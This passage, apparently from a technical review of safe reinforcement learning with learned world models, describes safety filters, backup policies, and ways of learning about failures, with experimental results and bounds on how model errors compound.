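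This gives −100 for immediate failure, about −64 for failure after 20 steps, 73 after 200 steps and 100 for no failure. The critic can therefore be read as an estimate of the time to failure. The discounted probability critic scores a failure $T$ steps away as $\gamma^T$, so the two critics give essentially the same information on different scales, except that Dyna-SAuR's critic also treats entering unknown territory as a failure.

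On this reward alone, a filter that always forces the car to brake would get a perfect score. Training therefore maximises $Q - c\,\|u\|_2$, which favours shorter vectors $u$ and so weaker limits. The constant $c$ was 0.1 for one task and 1 for the other. The penalty is very small compared with the 200-point range of $Q$, so it mainly affects the choice between filters that are about equally safe.

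The filter should work for any task policy, but training cannot cover them all. In half of the imagined episodes, the proposed actions come from the previous round's task policy with some noise added. In the other half, they are pure noise, correlated over time so that the agent moves around instead of jittering in place.

The imagined episodes start from three kinds of states. The table gives their shares in the two test tasks, CartPole and a two-legged walker:

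| Source of start states | CartPole | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary starts of the task | 5% | 10% |
| Imagined episodes that failed | 30% | 45% |
| Imagined episodes with high task reward | 65% | 45% |

The method takes states from failed episodes, 10 to 50 steps before the failure in CartPole and 20 to 100 steps before it in Walker. Recovery may be impossible from later states, as with the car at 9 metres. The method also uses states from high-reward episodes, where an over-cautious filter would harm task performance most, so that the filter policy gets enough practice to learn to be less cautious there.

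After each block of training, Dyna-SAuR tests the filter in 1,000 or 2,000 imagined episodes. Training stops when the average episode length stops increasing. This rule is practical but lenient, since a mediocre filter that has stopped improving would also meet it.

The task policy then trains on imagined transitions and on 40,000 real steps per round, with its actions passing through the fixed filter. It loses reward in proportion to how much the filter changes its action, which encourages it to propose actions that need no correction. The task policy's records contain the action it proposed, and the model's records contain the action executed after filtering.

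The new real data are used to update the model, and the filter and task policy are retrained from scratch. As transitions accumulate near the edge of the certain region, the seven networks' predictions begin to agree a little beyond it, and the next filter lets the agent go further. To test whether the model is accurate where it is certain, Eisele and colleagues compared the first five models of one CartPole run with the simulator on two grids of 81 × 81 states, with 32 actions per state. Every one-step prediction inside the certain region had an error below 0.01. The region of accurate predictions was considerably larger than the certain region, so the filter kept the agent out of many states that the model predicted well.

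### Results on CartPole and Walker

In the CartPole task, the cart had to reach a goal at position 4.1, on a track that ended at 4.8, without tilting the pole more than 0.42 radians (24 degrees). Moving fast requires tilting the pole, and arriving fast requires braking just before the end of the track, so a policy that performs well operates close to failure.

Walker is a simulated two-legged figure with 17 state variables and six actions. It earns reward for moving forward and fails if its body height leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2 or its torso tilts by more than 0.9 radians. Once the figure has jumped too high, no action can prevent the violation, so the filter has to limit the push-off.

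Eisele and colleagues compared Dyna-SAuR with three other methods, using 10 random seeds:

- PPO-Lagrangian is a model-free method that penalises violations.
- DH-RL learns its filter by interacting with a simulator.
- Infoprop-Dyna uses the same kind of learned model but has no safety mechanism.

Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than any of the methods it was compared with, and at most one failure per seed on CartPole. Its task performance was the best of the three safe methods on CartPole and about equal to PPO-Lagrangian's on Walker. Infoprop-Dyna scored higher in both tasks, which gives an idea of how much caution reduces task performance.

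These counts begin only after the initial data collection. Dyna-SAuR started with 30,000 real steps on CartPole and 4 million on Walker, collected without safety constraints. The two methods that could not use recorded data got the same number of real steps before counting began. This makes the comparison fair in that respect, but the result only covers further failures after a lot of data has been collected. Walker's initial dataset was as large as 100 rounds of later training. According to the paper, this much data was necessary because the model must be certain about a whole half-space of six-dimensional actions in each state, which requires dense coverage of the actions.

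The researchers also removed one part of the method at a time. With the older encoding of the half-space, CartPole training produced no reliable filter. Without the restrictiveness penalty, the CartPole filter remained good but task performance fell. Using only ordinary start states caused more failures and slightly lowered performance. Results on Walker were similar, and the older encoding again did the most harm. Changing the filter's discount factor to 0.98 or 0.995 made no significant difference on CartPole.

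On CartPole, the certain region grew far beyond the initial data, which came nowhere near the goal, and performance rose with it. On Walker, the region grew less and performance stagnated at a good level, although the agent learned a walking gait absent from the initial data. Eisele and colleagues conclude that their method does not yet expand the region efficiently in many dimensions. One likely reason is that the task policy is trained to maximize reward, and nothing directs it to where new data would help the model most. They suggest active exploration as a remedy. Retraining from scratch is also slow, taking about 40 minutes per filter for CartPole and 7 hours for Walker.

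### Learning from camera images

Dyna-SAuR assumes that sensors measure the state and that someone can write the failure set as limits on that state. Neither is true for a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The cameras do not show where the sweets lie inside the bag, and nobody has a practical formula for how they move.

For such tasks, *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) develops latent safety filters, which work on a latent state $z$, a compressed description of what the robot observes. The filters' learned parts include the world model's encoder, which turns camera images and the robot's own position readings into $z$, and its latent dynamics model, which predicts the next $z$ from the current one and an action.

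A failure classifier $\ell(z)$ then replaces the written definition of failure. It should be positive for safe states and negative for failures. Training minimises

$$\underset{\text{safe images}}{\text{average}}\ \max(0,\ \delta - \ell(z)) \;+\; \underset{\text{failure images}}{\text{average}}\ \max(0,\ \delta + \ell(z))$$

where the positive number $\delta$ stops the classifier from giving every state a score of zero. People label the images. For the bag of sweets, one researcher marked the frame in each of 1,300 recordings from which spilled sweets were visible, if there was one, which took about two and a half hours.

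The safety critic and the backup policy learn entirely from imagined episodes. Each episode starts from an observation picked at random from the dataset and encoded, because an arbitrary latent vector might not correspond to any possible scene. The model then predicts up to 25 steps, a limit that keeps the predictions from drifting too far from the data. In the previous section's terms, these episodes are branches from recorded situations. The critic learns from the discounted safety Bellman equation, with the classifier's output as the margin, and the backup policy learns to choose the actions with the highest critic values.

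This process requires no further real interaction. The model stays frozen, and Nakamura and colleagues do not return to step 1 of the loop. In use, the filter applies the critic to the latent state that the model predicts for the proposed action. Unlike Dyna-SAuR's filter, it switches completely to the backup policy unless the critic's value exceeds a small positive threshold.

### A toy car, falling blocks and a bag of sweets

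The first test was simple enough to solve exactly. A simulated car moved at a constant 1 m/s and could turn at up to 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn had a radius of 0.8 metres. It had to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. The filter learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving, using images and the car's heading. A second filter learned from the true state and dynamics.

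| Result | Learned from images | Learned from the true state |
|---|---|---|
| Doomed but classed as safe (share of all states) | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Recoverable but classed as unsafe (share of all states) | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Recoverable starts from which the backup policy stayed safe | 240 of 250 | 246 of 250 |

The image-based filter was thus slightly more cautious and its backup policy slightly worse. When Nakamura and colleagues removed all right turns from the training data, the filter classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. This gap made the filter more cautious in this case because the missing data covered a way to escape.

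In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It could touch and tilt the red blocks, so this is not a collision-avoidance problem. In one recorded failure, the critic predicted at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, that they could no longer be kept from falling. The classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28.

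The researchers compared the filter with a discounted probability critic of the kind that Srinivasan and colleagues introduced. Both used the same world model and classifier, and both guarded the same task policy from 50 starting positions:

| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Probability critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
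| Probability critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

With 50 attempts per row, the difference between 20 and 28 percent is only four failures and could be chance. The probability critic's sensitivity to its threshold is more striking. Halving the threshold prevented three more failures but kept the robot from finishing most of its attempts.

The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The dataset had 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of successful lifts and 150 of lifts that spilled sweets. A task policy that had learned a bad grip spilled at least one sweet in 11 of 15 attempts. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a good task policy, which spilled one sweet in one of its 15 attempts both with and without the filter.

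The same filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It did not prevent spills from bags of M&M's, which are stiffer and hold sweets of different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but that the dynamics model had not been trained on data showing how they behave. Later work has found the same weakness more generally. Cao and Bansal point out that errors in the world model carry over into the safety critic. In a simulated pouring task in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), the basic filter predicted too good an outcome and intervened too late.

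### When the latent state leaves out the hazard

A latent safety filter can only react to information that the encoder keeps. A world model is trained to predict its own next latent state or the next image, and it may do this well even if it drops a small object that matters for safety. Training in imagination then cannot teach the backup policy to avoid that object, because the imagined world does not contain it.

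Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested three ways of using the failure labels. The basic design trains a classifier on top of a finished world model. The second adds the labels to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate, small encoder on the labels only. They tested these designs on a ball in a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block that appeared in the camera images but not in the ball's position readings. The backup policy was a hand-written braking rule.

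The researchers set each filter's threshold to let through about 2 percent of dangerous actions. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other.

| Where the labels enter | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions blocked | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a finished world model | 0% | 30% | 39% |
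| Training of the world model itself | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 16% | 72% |

Without any filter, the ball also reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 37 percent of all episodes ended against a wall and 11 percent against the block. With the separate encoder, these shares fell to 6 and 1 percent. With each of the other two filters, at most 1 percent of episodes ended against a wall, partly because these filters often stopped the ball altogether.

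The classifier on the finished world model let through only about 2 percent of all dangerous actions, as intended, but 15 percent of those where the block was the danger. It met the overall target by being strict about walls, which it could detect. With the separate encoder, the classifier let through 3 percent of the actions where the block was the danger.

Mootz and colleagues used one maze and one type of world model, and trained the first two encoders only once, so it is unclear how often encoders lose information about hazards in other tasks. A separate safety encoder lets the filter detect the block, but a backup policy trained in the original latent space still cannot detect it unless the safety encoder gets its own dynamics model.

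### Changing the failure set at run time

A basic latent safety filter is trained for one fixed failure set. Suppose a robot sweeps candy across a table and must keep it out of the left corner. If the owner later wants to protect the right corner instead, someone has to train a new classifier, critic and backup policy.

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user specify the failure with a picture of the outcome to avoid. The encoder turns the picture into a latent state $z_c$. The margin then depends on how similar the current situation is to the picture:

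$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\,\text{sim}(\tilde{z}, \tilde{z}_c), \qquad \text{failure if } \ell(z; z_c) \le \delta$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The tilde marks the output of a projector, a small network that keeps only the features relevant to failure, such as the position of the sweets. The projector is trained on pairs of images with a known distance between the objects. Unlike the classifier, this margin also measures near misses.

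The method sets the threshold $\delta$ using held-out pairs of images that the user regards as the same failure. It picks the value at which it recognises a chosen share of these pairs, such as 90 percent. Raising this share makes the failure set larger, so the robot keeps a greater distance from it.

Each imagined training episode uses a random image from the dataset as the scene to avoid. The critic and the backup policy both receive the image's latent state as an extra input, so one pair of networks learns to avoid any scene in the dataset. The user can change the threshold $\delta$ later without retraining, because subtracting a constant from the margin lowers the solution of the safety Bellman equation by the same constant everywhere. Comparing the old critic's values with a new threshold therefore gives the same answer as training a new critic, though this holds exactly only if the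 old critic has learned the true solution.

Agrawal and colleagues first tested the method on the toy car, using 50 images as constraints and 250 recoverable starts. They tested the filters for a fixed obstacle only on the obstacle those filters had learned.

| Filter | Doomed states classed as safe (share of doomed states) | Starts from which the backup policy stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacle, true state | 3.0% | 96.0% |
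| Any obstacle, true state | 5.0% | 98.8% |
| Fixed obstacle, images | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 83.6% |

The filter that takes its constraint as an image missed roughly twice the share of doomed states that the filter for a fixed obstacle missed, but its backup policy did about as well. Variety in the training constraints was important, since the filter missed 22 percent of doomed states when it was trained with only nine typical images as constraints.

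The projector was useful for measuring similarity, but using its output as the policy's input was harmful. When the critic and the backup policy received only projected latent states, the backup policy kept the car safe for only 50.4 percent of the starting states. The projector had kept the car's position but dropped its heading, which the policy needs to steer away from an obstacle.

A person used a real robot arm to sweep sweets towards a forbidden region that differed from run to run. The researchers then replayed 30 of these recordings with the AnySafe filter switched on. The sweets were closer to the region than the threshold allowed in fewer than 2 percent of the recorded states. For comparison, the researchers trained three basic latent filters, each for one fixed region. When the forbidden region lay between two of those regions, AnySafe detected the danger but none of the three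 fixed filters did.

The picture has to resemble scenes from the world model's training data, so a user cannot yet protect against accidents of a kind missing from that dataset. The projector also needs detailed labels, which in the sweeping task were the positions of the objects in 300 recordings.

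## How can a model learn about failures that the agent must avoid?

A learned model predicts failure well only if its data include failures or states close to them, but a backup policy exists to keep the agent away from those states. The methods in the previous section gathered risky data before training began, which is not an option when a single failure can wreck the machine. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 150 lifts that spilled sweets, and Dyna-SAuR started from up to 4 million steps without safety constraints.

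Data collected cautiously can also mislead a model. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes robots whose operators step in whenever a collision is near. The recordings end in states that are harmless in themselves, but from which the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. Suppose a tether catches the test car whenever it comes within 5 metres of the wall. The log then contains the car at 9 metres and 10 m/s but no crash, so a safety critic would learn that this state is safe, even though the car could not have avoided the wall without the tether.

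Such a log has no examples of what counts as failure, and it may not show how the system behaves close to failure either. For the car, only the lack of crash examples is a problem, because brakes work the same way at 9 metres as at 90. A tipping block is harder to model, because a model trained only on upright blocks has no data on how they fall. A written rule or a human label can tell the agent that a fallen block is a failure, but the model still needs data, or a lucky extrapolation, to predict the fall.

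### Replaying recorded failures

One way out is to get more use from failures that have already happened. Recovery RL does this with violations recorded in advance. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, use the failures that the agent itself causes while learning:

1. The agent learns in the real environment by Q-learning, or by a neural-network version of it if the states are continuous. A statistical test tracks how often episodes end in an unsafe state, and interrupts the agent if the rate is probably above a permitted level $\lambda$.
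2. A program divides the visited states into boxes. Every unsafe state must lie in an unsafe box, and a limited share of safe states may end up there too. The log supplies the probabilities of moving from one box to another.
3. A solver looks for the smallest set of boxes and actions in which the agent would reach an unsafe box with a probability above $\lambda$. It favours actions with high Q-values, because the agent is most likely to choose them.
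4. The agent practises in this small model. Each step draws the next box and then picks a recorded transition that leads there. Reaching an unsafe state brings a penalty, which Q-learning passes back to the earlier actions.
5. The agent returns to the real environment.

The small model in step 3 is a counterexample in the formal-verification sense, meaning that it disproves the claim that the agent is safe enough. This is unrelated to counterfactuals. Every transition the agent practises on occurred, and only the order is new, so the model cannot produce an impossible next state. However, consecutive transitions may not line up exactly, because one may end in a different part of a box from where the next one starts.

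Ji and Filieri tested the method on three grid-like tasks and a simulated Mars rover. The safety rate is the share of training episodes in which the agent avoided unsafe states.

| Task | Safety rate, standard learning | Safety rate, with replay |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete grid | 30% | 57% |
| Frozen lake (slippery grid) | 34% | 44% |
| Continuous grid | 55% | 69% |
| Mars rover | 68% | 78% |

The paper's headline improvement of 40.3 percent is the average relative increase in these rates. The number of unsafe episodes fell by less, about 29 percent on average. Rewards were similar or better in the three grids and somewhat lower for the rover. On a laptop, the solver took at most about 4 seconds per problem on average.

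The method's main drawback is that the agent has to reach an unsafe state before it can learn to avoid it. On the discrete grid, 43 percent of training episodes still ended in failure. The method lowers the value of risky actions but never forbids them, and Ji and Filieri's proof that learning converges relies on the agent eventually visiting every reachable unsafe state. This is acceptable if a failure does little harm. The method also trains only one policy, although its small models, which contain little except routes to failure, would be well suited to training a backup policy.

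### Generating failures from safe recordings

Xue and colleagues address the case where the log contains no violations. Their method, PROCO, published in May 2026, starts from this log and a written description of the safety rule. A large language model turns the description into a cost function, a short program that marks states as safe or unsafe. They instruct the model to write a conservative function that also marks states close to a violation as unsafe.

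PROCO then checks the function against data. The function must identify every real unsafe sample in a set of up to 100, and the share of safe recordings that it marks as unsafe must fall within a chosen range. If it fails either check, the language model receives the results and tries again.

The unsafe training examples come from a learned model, an ensemble of networks fitted to the safe recordings. Starting from a recorded state, the current policy acts in the model for a few steps with some noise added. PROCO keeps the rollout only if it reaches a state that the cost function marks as unsafe. Xue and colleagues call these examples counterfactual, though they branch from recorded states and aren't counterfactuals in the strict sense. The safety critic learns from them with the discounted safety Bellman equation, using the most dangerous next state that any network in the ensemble predicts.

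The conservative cost function also limits the damage from model errors. Xue and colleagues prove that these errors can weaken the critic's warning about a doomed state by up to

$$\gamma^{t}\, t\, K\, \delta$$

where $t$ is the number of steps until the failure, $\delta$ bounds the model's error per step, and $K$ measures how strongly the expected violation responds to errors in the state. Take the car at 9 metres under full braking. It hits the wall after 14 steps, but if the cost function marks everything within 3 metres of the wall as unsafe, the model has to predict only 8 steps. The drawback is that a car that brakes at 12 metres and stops with 2 metres to spare now counts as a failure too.

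Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods for learning safe policies from recordings and tested them on 17 simulated tasks in which robots had to avoid hazards or keep below a speed limit. They counted an agent as safe in a task if its normalised cost was at most 1, which still allows some violations.

| Method | Safe tasks, without → with PROCO | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
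| LSPC | 2 → 8 of 17 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 → 12 of 17 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 → 15 of 17 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |

All three methods greatly improved safety but cut the reward by half or more. A safe agent could never have earned some of the lost reward, but some agents hardly did the task any more. In one car-navigation task, FISOR's reward dropped from 0.80 to 0.03.

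Both the model and the cost function contributed to safety. Safety fell significantly when the researchers dropped the model and only relabelled the recordings, and it was also poor when they used a cost function that was not conservative or had not been checked against data. They then compared PROCO's critic with one trained on many real violations, and found that PROCO's critic almost never classified a state as safe when the other classified it as unsafe.

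These results probably overstate how well the method would work with truly cautious data. To make the safe datasets, Xue and colleagues deleted the unsafe data from recordings of agents that had broken the rules, but kept states from which a violation was unavoidable. The model therefore had data from situations just short of a violation, which a careful operator would not provide. A cost function also cannot supply dynamics that are missing from the data. In the navigation tasks, where the model was harder to learn, longer rollouts made the final policy less safe.

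### People as judges of imagined behaviour

Writing a cost function requires state variables that a program can check, such as distance or speed. With camera images, it is often easier to have a person judge the scene. ReQueST, the method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), fits a model to recorded behaviour, uses it to generate imagined episodes and asks a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns from the labels, and the agent plans with both models.

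ReQueST searches for episodes whose labels would be informative. Some have high predicted reward, which exposes behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. Others have low predicted reward, so that the user sees plenty of behaviour predicted to be unsafe and can correct the label. The rest are episodes for which several reward models predict different rewards, or episodes unlike any labelled so far.

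In a simple navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map and started the test in the opposite corner, next to a trap. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents trained with labels only from real episodes failed 75 percent of the time, because they had rarely been near the trap during training. The labels came from simulated users, and the task was unusually favourable because ReQueST could get labels for any point on the map, whether or not its dynamics model predicted a way to reach it. The experiment shows that labels for unvisited states are useful, but it hardly tests the dynamics model's predictions near failure.

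In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test with real people. The agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. The data for the model came from twenty contractors, who spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena with instructions not to fall. Labelling took another 10 hours. For each imagined clip, a contractor drew a curve of how well the agent was doing and dropped it to the minimum as soon as the agent came too close to the edge.

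Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a model-free agent, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. Contractors' mistakes caused all of the falls in ReQueST's training. But the ReQueST agent was less capable, collecting two apples on average instead of three.

Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the model and collected new labels. The agent's safety did not change significantly. This is the most direct evidence that a model can support safe behaviour without any data on the failure. It worked because people could mark a warning zone near the arena's edge as bad, so the model never had to predict a fall correctly. Rahtz and colleagues note that a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor has no such zone, because the cup goes from safe to broken almost at once. They suggest practising with plastic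 cups and hoping that the model generalises.

### Safety justifications and a count of zero

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues found that ReQueST's search for informative episodes was slow (*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, July 2026). In a car-racing game, the search took more than three minutes to produce one 50-step clip. In their own method, DROPJ, a person instead drives inside the world model for about five minutes and occasionally leaves the imagined road on purpose.

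The person then compares pairs of short clips from these drives. DROPJ first asks whether each clip is safe, and asks which one is better only if both are. The reward model turns the total predicted rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ of the two clips into a probability that the person prefers the first:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

If both clips are safe and the first is better, the training target is 0.75, which the model matches when $R_1$ exceeds $R_2$ by about 1.1. If only the second clip is unsafe, the target is 1. No finite difference in reward produces a prediction of exactly 1, so training keeps widening the gap between the safe clip's reward and the unsafe one's, which gives safety priority over speed.

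After 500 comparisons, which took about an hour, the car drove on the grass significantly less than cars trained on plain preferences. It scored lower because it slowed down for bends. A car trained on a second person's answers never touched the grass in its test drives. The method tolerated many wrong answers about which of two safe clips was better, but it failed when more than about 15 percent of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

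Kazantzidis and colleagues report zero unsafe states during training, against roughly 50,000 steps on the grass for a model-free agent. The zero includes only the learning agent's own steps in the real game, and the agent took none before deployment. Its world model was trained on 600 episodes of 1,000 steps each that the researchers had played in the real game. They drove mostly safely but sometimes took unsafe actions on purpose, to stand in for past failures. These unsafe actions were left out of the count, whereas Rahtz and colleagues counted their contractors' falls, so the two projects' safety figures are not comparable.

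The count of zero is fair if the recordings already exist, for example from years of ordinary driving that included some accidents. If people have to make new recordings, the human drivers take on part of the agent's risk. That risk may be smaller than 600 episodes suggests, since the car still mostly stayed on the road when the model was trained on only 25 episodes, though performance collapsed with 10.

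Human judges cannot correct the model's physics. A person can recognise a crash in an imagined clip but usually can't tell that a car that stops in time on screen would have crashed in reality. Distorted images also make clips hard to judge. When two people judged the same 600 pairs, both skipped 172 of them, partly because the model produced scenes that made no sense.

ReQueST and DROPJ both choose actions by simulating many random action sequences and picking the best, instead of training a backup policy. In the apple task, this took about 15 minutes for a 15-second episode, even with 50 computers, which is far too slow for an emergency. The human labels could still be useful for a backup policy, since Nakamura and colleagues trained their failure classifier on similar labels. Labels on imagined clips could also cover accidents that nobody has recorded, if the world model can depict them.

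### Exploring for the model's sake

The remaining option is to collect the missing data on purpose, as close to failure as the agent can safely go. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) separates two questions that a cautious design tends to merge, namely which of the model's predictions the policy can rely on and which new data would improve the model most. A policy that avoids uncertain states handles the first question well, but if it also collects the data, the model stays uncertain about those states.

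Chen and colleagues express this blind spot as a bound. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{normal}}$ be the model's average error over the states and actions that the policy normally meets, and $\varepsilon_{\text{disturbed}}$ the average error after a disturbance such as a skid. Then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{disturbed}} \le \kappa\,\varepsilon_{\text{normal}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest factor by which the disturbance makes any situation more frequent. If skids lead to some situations 50 times as often as normal driving does, the error after a skid can be up to 50 times as large. If those situations never occur in normal driving, there is no finite $\kappa$, and accuracy in normal driving guarantees nothing about skids.

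Their method, RECON, belongs to imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a reward. It trains two policies in one world model. The main policy does the task, and an explorer collects data. Their rewards in imagination are

$$r_{\text{main}} = D - \alpha U, \qquad r_{\text{explorer}} = D + \beta\, U G$$

Here $D$ measures how much the behaviour resembles the expert's, and $U$ is the disagreement among an ensemble of models. The main policy loses reward for uncertainty, while the explorer gains reward for it in proportion to $G$, a score between 0 and 1 for how well the main policy could recover. To compute $G$, RECON lets the main policy take over at the end of the explorer's imagined episode, simulates five steps and checks whether the behaviour resembles the expert's again. The explorer therefore gains little reward from states where the models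 already agree or from which the main policy could not recover.

In each 500-step episode in the real environment, the explorer controls 150 steps, in 15 short bursts, and the main policy controls the rest. Only the main policy remains after training. Chen and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL, an earlier method with the same cautious objective for the main policy but no explorer. They used eight simulated tasks and three training runs for each.

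On expert data, the 15-step prediction errors of RECON's model were 7 to 38 percent lower in six tasks and about the same in the other two. The researchers also tested the trained policies under noise, delays, and sudden pushes or changed dynamics. RECON did better in 19 of 24 combinations of task and disturbance, and worse in four. The largest gain in success rate, from 5 to 85 percent, came in closing a tap with delayed actions. An explorer rewarded for uncertainty alone, without the recoverability score, did worse later in training, most clearly in a maze and a walking task.

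Backup policies should have the same blind spot, because the bound does not depend on imitation. A task policy behind a strict filter also collects most of its data where the model is already accurate. This fits the slow growth on Walker of the region where Dyna-SAuR's model is certain. An explorer for a backup policy could use a similar reward, with $G$ replaced by the probability that the backup policy still avoids the failure set. It would then drive the car to 11 metres from the wall, where the model's predictions are uncertain but the car can still brake in time.

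It is not yet known whether this would be safe. In RECON, recovery means a return to expert-like behaviour, and the score uses the best of the last three simulated steps. A robot arm that knocks over a glass and then resumes its task could therefore score well. The experiments measured task performance and model error but did not count the failures the explorer caused.

The explorer also needs a reliable estimate of recoverability in the states where the model is least reliable. Chen and colleagues leave better estimates far from the data to future work. If the model overestimates how well the car brakes, the explorer may treat 9 metres as recoverable and worth visiting, and the missing data would then come from a real crash.

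## What happens to the backup policy when the model is wrong?

Overestimating the brakes in the learned model causes errors in a finished safety filter, just as it would during exploration. Suppose the test car brakes at 6 m/s² in the model but only 5 m/s² in reality. From 10 m/s, it stops in 100/12 = 8.3 metres in the model and 10 metres in reality. When the car is 9 metres from the wall, a safety critic trained in this model gives it a margin of +0.7 metres, although a crash is already certain. The filter lets the task policy keep driving until the car is about 8.3 metres from the wall. The backup policy then brakes as hard as it can, but the car hits the wall at about 4 m/s.

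If the imagined car brakes at only 4 m/s², the filter takes over at 12.5 metres instead of 10. This slows the task policy needlessly but is still safe.

These errors do not cancel. If one car uses the first model and another uses the second, their average braking estimate is exactly right and their average estimated stopping distance, 10.4 metres, is slightly cautious, but one car still crashes. Real driving also tends to expose only the first error, because blocked actions leave no record.

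In this example only the timing goes wrong, because full braking is the best action in either model. When the backup policy has a choice of actions, a wrong model can also make it choose badly. Suppose the car at 9 metres could swerve and clear the wall by 0.3 metres. In the model that overestimates the brakes, braking stops the car 0.7 metres short of the wall, which looks better than swerving, so the backup policy brakes and the car crashes.

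### How a small error per step adds up

A backup policy's training depends on many predictions in a row. To bound their combined error, theorists often measure the error of one step by the total variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, the model's probability of hitting the wall in the next step is off by at most $\varepsilon$.

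Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, work out how this error grows by tracking how much the real and the predicted distributions overlap. Their argument can be put in terms of two episodes that run side by side under the same policy, one real and one imagined:

1. Two distributions at a distance of $\varepsilon$ have a share of $1-\varepsilon$ in common. It is therefore possible to draw the real and the imagined next state together so that they are identical with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.
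2. Both episodes start in the same state. As long as they have stayed identical, each further step keeps them identical with at least this probability.
3. After $H$ steps, they are still identical with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$.
4. Identical episodes either both fail or both stay safe, so the two failure probabilities can differ only through the remaining cases.

This gives

$$|\hat{p}_{\text{fail}} - p_{\text{fail}}| \;\le\; 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H \;\le\; H\varepsilon$$

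where $\hat{p}_{\text{fail}}$ is the predicted probability of failure within $H$ steps and $p_{\text{fail}}$ the real one. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 50$, which is five seconds of driving at ten steps a second, the bound is 0.05. If the agent may fail in at most 1 percent of episodes, the possible error is five times the target. Even a backup policy that never fails in the model could then fail in almost 5 percent of real episodes. To guarantee the target, the error per step would have to be at most 0.0002.

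The same bound limits how well the model can compare actions. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers a selector that simulates each option and then judges the outcome. Its error for each option is at most $H\varepsilon$ plus the error of the judgement, which for a backup policy would come from the failure classifier. The selector is guaranteed to pick the best option only if that option beats every other by more than twice this total. In the example, the gap would have to exceed 10 percentage points even with a perfect classifier, so the selector may still choose steering when braking fails 3 percent of the time and steering fails 9 percent.

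In practice the bound is often far too pessimistic. For larger errors the simple form $H\varepsilon$ can exceed 1, even though two probabilities can differ by at most 1. The classic simulation lemma, which bounds errors in discounted sums of reward, can also exceed the largest possible error. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no value can exceed 100, yet a per-step error of 0.02 gives a bound of 198. Lobel and Parr's version gives 66 for the same error.

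Total variation also counts harmless differences as much as harmful ones. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this makes it a poor fit for deterministic models. If a model predicts a single next position and is off by one millimetre, the predicted and real distributions don't overlap, so the distance is 1, its maximum, and the bound is useless.

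A better measure for such models is how far the prediction lies from the truth, provided that nearby states have similar values. Jiang expresses this condition by requiring that the values of two states differ by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between them. For the car at 10 m/s, an error of 1 centimetre in position changes the margin by 1 centimetre, and an error of 0.01 m/s in speed changes it by about 2 centimetres. Small errors therefore stay small for a single step but add up over time. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, extend this analysis to models that also learn the reward, and find that the bound is tighter if the learned dynamics, the reward and the policy all respond only weakly to small changes in the state. Backup policies are a hard case for this approach because nearby states can have very different outcomes, as when a millimetre's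 difference can determine whether a tipping block falls.

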